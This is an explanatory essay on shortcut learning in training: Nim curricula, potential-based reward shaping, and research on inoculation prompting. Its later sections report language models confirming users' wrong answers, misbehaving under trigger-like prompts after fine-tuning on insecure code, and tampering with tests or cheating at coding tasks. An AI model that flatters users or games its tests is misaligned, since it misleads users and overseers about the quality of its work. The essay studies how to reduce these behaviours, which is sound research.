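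In the one-pile version, for example, suppose each player takes between one and five matches per turn, and whoever takes the last match wins. The correct strategy is to leave a multiple of 6. Whatever the opponent then takes, the player can take enough to make six between them, and so eventually takes the last match. A coarser rule is to leave a multiple of 3. Every multiple of 6 is also a multiple of 3, so this rule never excludes the right move, but it often allows a wrong one as well.

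| Matches in the pile | Correct number to take | Numbers that leave a multiple of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1 | 1 or 4 |
| 14 | 2 | 2 or 5 |
| 15 | 3 | 3 |
| 16 | 4 | 1 or 4 |
| 17 | 5 | 2 or 5 |

If a player takes 1 of 16 matches, 15 are left, and the opponent can win by taking 3 to leave 12. The coarser rule treats 13 and 16 alike because both leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, while the full strategy distinguishes them because they leave remainders of 1 and 4 when divided by 6. Mathematicians call groups of remainders like these *cosets*, and Villani and colleagues used them to identify the intermediate rules.

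A player who knows only the coarser rule, and guesses when it allows two moves, will be right every time with 15 matches and half the time with the other four piles, which averages to 60%. A learner whose score levels off near 60% has therefore probably learned the coarser rule, and we can infer this without examining its internals. Villani and colleagues looked for such plateaus in their models' performance and found that changing the curriculum could make a model learn an intermediate rule or get it past that rule.

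The same five piles suggest how a curriculum could encourage or discourage a shortcut. Suppose a player always takes the smallest number that leaves a multiple of 3. This habit gives the correct move for 13, 14 and 15, so a course that starts with those piles has only congruent cases at first. Starting with 16 and 17 would expose the habit's failures immediately. But those two piles agree with a different habit, taking the largest number that leaves a multiple of 3, which fails on 13 and 14. Ordering the cases to discourage one shortcut can therefore easily encourage another.

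It is less clear how long the effect of a curriculum lasts. Sahasrabudhe (2026), in *Marginals Before Conditionals*, trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on a task where each input had several possible answers and a separate marker picked out the right one. The networks first learned which answers were possible and guessed among them. After a delay, they suddenly learned to use the marker. The length of the delay depended on the size of the training set, not on the number of possible answers. A learner may therefore rely on a coarse rule only temporarily, provided that training continues to include cases where the rule isn't enough.

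Other evidence suggests that early reliance on a shortcut can last. MIT's *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* describes language models that learned to track the order of shuffled objects by one of two methods. The method that relied on a heuristic took longer to learn and did worse on long sequences. One of the researchers thinks that heuristics used early in training become built into the model. However, the comparison is between models that happened to learn different methods, so the heuristic might be a symptom of a poor start and not the cause of the later problems.

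No training order will help much if the correct strategy is too hard for the learner. In Nim with several piles, the winning move depends on whether each column has an odd or even number of 1s when the pile sizes are written in binary. Zhou and Riis, in *Impartial Games* (2022), found that a program trained by self-play struggled with piles of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. It quickly mastered a version with the same piles in which each player could take only their own matches. Taking one match at a time is enough in that version, so the program doesn't need the odd-or-even rule. *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (2024) cites further experiments on how errors in the training labels can obstruct a curriculum for such rules.

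### Bonuses that leave the best policy alone

A badly chosen shaping reward creates a new shortcut. The potential-based bonuses of Ng, Harada and Russell avoid this, and the proof takes a few lines of algebra.

The bonus for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$. If the mouse passes through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, its discounted bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

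Everything in between cancels, because whatever the mouse gains for arriving in a state, it pays back on leaving. If the maze ends at $s_T$ and the designer has given that state a potential of 0, the first term is 0 too. (It also shrinks to nothing if the maze goes on forever and the potentials are bounded.) That leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the mouse started. Write $Q(s,a)$ for the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and continuing as well as possible. With the bonuses it becomes

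$$Q'(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\Phi(s).$$

The same amount comes off every action, so the best action is still the best.

Imagine three squares in a row, with the corner on the left, the mouse in the middle and the cheese on the right. The cheese is worth 1 point and ends the maze, and γ is 0.9. A careless designer wants to encourage the mouse towards the corner. One way is to give the corner a potential of 2 and the other squares 0. Another is to pay 0.2 points each time the mouse arrives in the corner. The table shows the total discounted return:

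| What the mouse does | No bonus | Potential-based bonus | 0.2 for each arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the cheese | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Visits the corner once, then the cheese | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1.01 |
| Goes in and out of the corner forever | 0 | 0 | 1.05 |

With the potential-based bonus, the mouse earns 1.8 points for stepping into the corner and loses 2 for stepping out. Discounted by one step, that loss is also worth 1.8, so the two cancel. With the plain bonus, the mouse loses nothing by leaving, so its best policy is to go back and forth and never eat. The potential of the final state also matters. If reaching the corner ended the maze, the mouse would keep its 1.8 points, and the designer would have mistakenly made the corner worth more than the cheese.

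Potential-based shaping can keep a designer from adding a shortcut to the reward, but it can't remove one that comes from the choice of training cases. When the cheese is in the corner of a maze, going to the corner and going to the cheese are equally good, and the bonuses don't change that. Basing the potential on the distance to the cheese makes no difference, since every step towards the cheese in those mazes is also a step towards the corner.

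Potential-based reward shaping doesn't reliably speed up learning. In *Understanding Reward Shaping in Planning*, Shuhailo, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026) trained the same program with nine reward schemes on problems from a 2023 planning competition. It solved 41.6% of them with potential-based bonuses and 40.4% with a single reward at the end. The bonuses helped most with stacking blocks (70.2% against 62.9%) and slightly hurt in a ferry-loading problem (5.5% against 7.4%), and they often led to longer solutions. Some schemes that weren't potential-based did much worse overall, including one that rewarded relative improvement and solved 28.1%.

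Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, argue that designers have been asking for the wrong guarantee, namely that a bonus leaves the ideal policy unchanged. This guarantee is of little use if training never gets near the ideal policy. Designers add bonuses to improve results, and bonuses that change the ideal policy often do, but they can also hold a learner back. For example, a robot rewarded for walking like a person may never discover a faster gait that looks nothing like a person's.

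Their method trains two policies side by side. One, $\pi_H$, pursues only the shaping reward. The other, π, pursues the task reward and the shaping reward together, on the condition that it does at least as well at the task as the first:

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi)+H(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi)\ge J(\pi_H),$$

where $J$ is the return on the task and $H$ the return from shaping. In practice, the program gives the task reward a weight of $1+\lambda$ and adjusts λ as it goes. When π falls behind $\pi_H$ on the task, λ rises and the task counts for more. When π is ahead, λ falls, and the shaping reward has more influence. Each policy collects half the experience and both learn from all of it, so the second policy needs no extra data.

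Lee and colleagues tested this method on 29 simulated robot tasks and report that it beat ordinary training with the benchmarks' own carefully engineered rewards. They also asked non-experts to write shaping rewards. Ordinary training often failed with these rewards, but the new method could match the performance achieved with experts' rewards.

However, the condition only requires a policy to do the task at least as well as $\pi_H$. In the three-square maze with 0.2 points per arrival, $\pi_H$ goes in and out of the corner forever and has a task return of 0. Every policy meets that standard, so going in and out forever is still allowed and still has the highest combined return. The method should therefore work best when the shaping reward is flawed but useful. It also can't correct a bad habit that doesn't lower the task return, such as going to the corner when the cheese is always there.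 The penalty for unnecessary tool calls that Yang and colleagues used is a different kind of extra reward, because it is meant to change which policy is best.

### Changing what agreeing examples teach

*Inoculation prompting* is meant for designers who have only congruent data and no practical way to make conflict cases. The designer adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leaves the instruction out when the model is in use. In one of two papers called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues give an example in which every training reply is in Spanish and in capitals. If the training prompts include "You always speak in Spanish", the model later writes in capitals but still answers in English.

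The other paper, *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), applied the idea to agreement with users. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2B, a small language model, on 1,000 conversations about the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two others exactly. In each, the user suggested an answer and the model praised the user, agreed, and worked through the solution. The user was always right, so agreeing was a perfect shortcut and the conflict share was 0.

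After training, the researchers had users suggest wrong answers and counted how often the model confirmed them. Adding an instruction such as "Behave as if the above solution is correct" during training generally made the model confirm fewer wrong answers, both on the same kind of problem and on others. Most of the instructions that worked slightly lowered accuracy on the original task. Warning the model during the test that the user might be wrong, without changing the training, made only a minor difference.

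Changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" made the instruction much less effective. Asking the model in training to praise the user reduced its praise but not its agreement with wrong answers. An instruction seems to protect against the behaviour it names but not against a related one, even when the two always occur together in training.

A second experiment by Wichers and colleagues fits the definition of a shortcut even more closely. Llama 3 8B learned to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, every review that mentioned ambiance deserved a 3 or 4, and every other review deserved less. The test data reversed this pattern. Telling the model during training that reviews mentioning ambiance score higher recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. Instructions that named the wrong feature, such as food or shoe size, were much less effective.

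### Why asking for the shortcut might weaken it

Wichers and colleagues suggest that the instruction takes away the pressure to learn. If the model already agrees with the user because the prompt tells it to, training has little left to change. Similarly, Kamin's rats learned almost nothing about the light because the noise already predicted the shock.

Their simple mathematical account makes this precise. Let $T_0$ be how often the model agrees with wrong answers before training, $T_s$ how often it does so when the instruction is present, and $T^*$ the rate that the training data teaches. After training with the instruction, the rate without it is

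$$T_{\text{after}}=T_0+k\,(T^*-T_s),$$

where $k$ is the fraction of the change that carries over to prompts without the instruction. Suppose the model agrees 20% of the time by itself and 90% of the time when told to, the data teach it to agree always, and $k$ is 1. Ordinary training would take it from 20% to 100%. Inoculated training has only ten points left to teach, so the model ends at 30%.

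In this account, inoculation limits how much training strengthens a shortcut but doesn't remove one that existed before training. The rate of the behaviour ends below $T_0$ only if the instruction produces more of it than the training data contain, which happened in one of the paper's tests.

The evidence for the account is moderately good. Instructions that produced more of the behaviour before training usually did more to prevent the model from learning it, with correlations of 0.57 for agreement with users and 0.90 for the restaurant reviews. In a separate test with GPT-4.1 mini, $k$ was close to 1 across a range of traits. When the researchers tried in the same test to teach empathy while inoculating against playfulness, the model learned neither, probably because an instruction to be playful already makes replies more empathetic. An instruction that brings out the correct strategy along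 with the shortcut will prevent the model from learning either.

Inoculation may work partly because a model can tie whatever it learns to any fixed sentence that appears throughout training, relevant or not, and show less of what it learned when that sentence is absent. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) cites an analysis that attributes some of inoculation's success to this. It can't be the whole explanation, because unrelated instructions did much worse than relevant ones in the original experiments.

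### Later tests and criticism

Africa and Holmes repeated the agreement experiment on larger and newer models. They used a variant called stratified inoculation, which adds examples that lack the unwanted behaviour. They also tried their own method, which replaces the English instruction with a new token that users can't type. The table shows how often the models agreed with a wrong answer when the prompt didn't instruct them to.

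| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Stratified inoculation | Invented token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 29.8% | 17.7% | 27.4% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 14.9% | 14.7% | 18.1% |

Stratified inoculation helped Qwen but made no difference to the other model, and the clean examples may have contributed to Qwen's gain. A third model, Gemma-4-31B, didn't become more likely to agree with wrong answers after ordinary fine-tuning, so there was no increase to prevent. Training in which the user is always right evidently doesn't strengthen the shortcut in every model. It did in Qwen, at least under prompts that encouraged agreement, where the rate of agreement with wrong answers rose from 51% before fine-tuning to 73.2% afterwards.

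The main criticism is that inoculation hides a behaviour behind the instruction. In Africa and Holmes's experiments on harmful advice, models trained with stratified inoculation gave misaligned answers between 12% and 32% of the time when a user typed the training instruction, counting only cases where the test was informative. Prompts that resemble the instruction can also trigger the behaviour by accident. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an instruction to be evil, and the models later misbehaved under some harmless system prompts. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), a model that had learned to link bad behaviour with a "quarantine" token scored 0.21 for misalignment under an ordinary prompt, 0.43 under one that mentioned a simulation and 0.51 under one that mentioned quarantine.

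The wanted behaviour can also come to depend on the instruction. As the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don't Inoculate Everything* explains, if every example of a skill comes with the instruction, nothing in training indicates that the model should use the skill without it. Stratified inoculation addresses both problems. In the full paper, it let through less unwanted behaviour than uniform inoculation in all 36 comparisons, and the difference was statistically clear in 33. *Sealing conditional misalignment in inoculation prompting* (Gautam and Shah, 2026) reports that further training for consistent behaviour across prompts also reduces the problem.

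Wichers and colleagues tested only fine-tuning on written examples, where the replies are fixed in advance. In reinforcement learning, the instruction also changes what the model tries, and results conflict. *Countdown-Code* (2026) gave two Qwen models an arithmetic task that they could pass by tampering with its test. They did so almost every time when the prompt hinted at the loophole and almost never when it didn't. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), models inoculated during reinforcement learning on coding tasks still cheated between 23% and 45% of the time, depending on the system prompt, and lost most of the accuracy that training normally adds. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, by Wong, Engels and Nanda, compared inoculation with penalties for detected cheating, in a coding task and in medical conversations that partly rewarded flattery. Africa and Holmes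 summarise inoculation's protection there as partial.

*Vili Kohonen's Shortform* argues that developers shouldn't use inoculation against reward hacking at all, because it is better suited to stopping bad data from affecting behaviour elsewhere. According to Africa and Holmes, Anthropic has used inoculation as part of high-risk training for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

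### What the designer has to know beforehand

These methods demand very different amounts of knowledge about the shortcut.

| Method | What the designer must know about the shortcut | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial choice of cases | Nothing specific | A way to produce conflict cases, and a correct reward in them |
| Curriculum | Which coarser rule to expect, and which cases contradict it | Control over the order of training |
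| Potential-based bonuses | Nothing, but they only avoid adding a shortcut | A potential of 0 in final states |
| Improvement over the shaped policy | Nothing specific | A task reward that exposes the shortcut, and a shaping reward that is some use |
| Inoculation prompting | Enough to describe it in words | A model that follows the instruction |

Designing a curriculum is unusually easy for Nim, because the designer can use arithmetic to list the likely shortcuts. Few real tasks allow this. Inoculation has a similar difficulty, because precise instructions protected better than vague ones in the restaurant experiment. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* reports only one instruction that eventually worked on a more complex behaviour, and much of that instruction was taken from the prompt that had generated the training data. A developer who knows that much about the problem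 could often filter the data or correct the reward instead.

An adversary can work without a description of the shortcut, but only if the simulator can vary the feature the shortcut depends on. A designer who has never thought about the cheese's position may not build a simulator that can change it. Designers can rarely generate every relevant situation for a language model, so another option is to restrict the learning itself. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* (2026) adds a penalty when training changes how the model predicts the words of the prompt, but leaves its answers free to change. Cheating stayed below 3% in three tasks where standard training produced rates of up to 100%, and the researchers didn't have to identify the exploit first. Like other methods that keep a model close to its starting point, the penalty probably wouldn't remove a shortcut the model already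 had.
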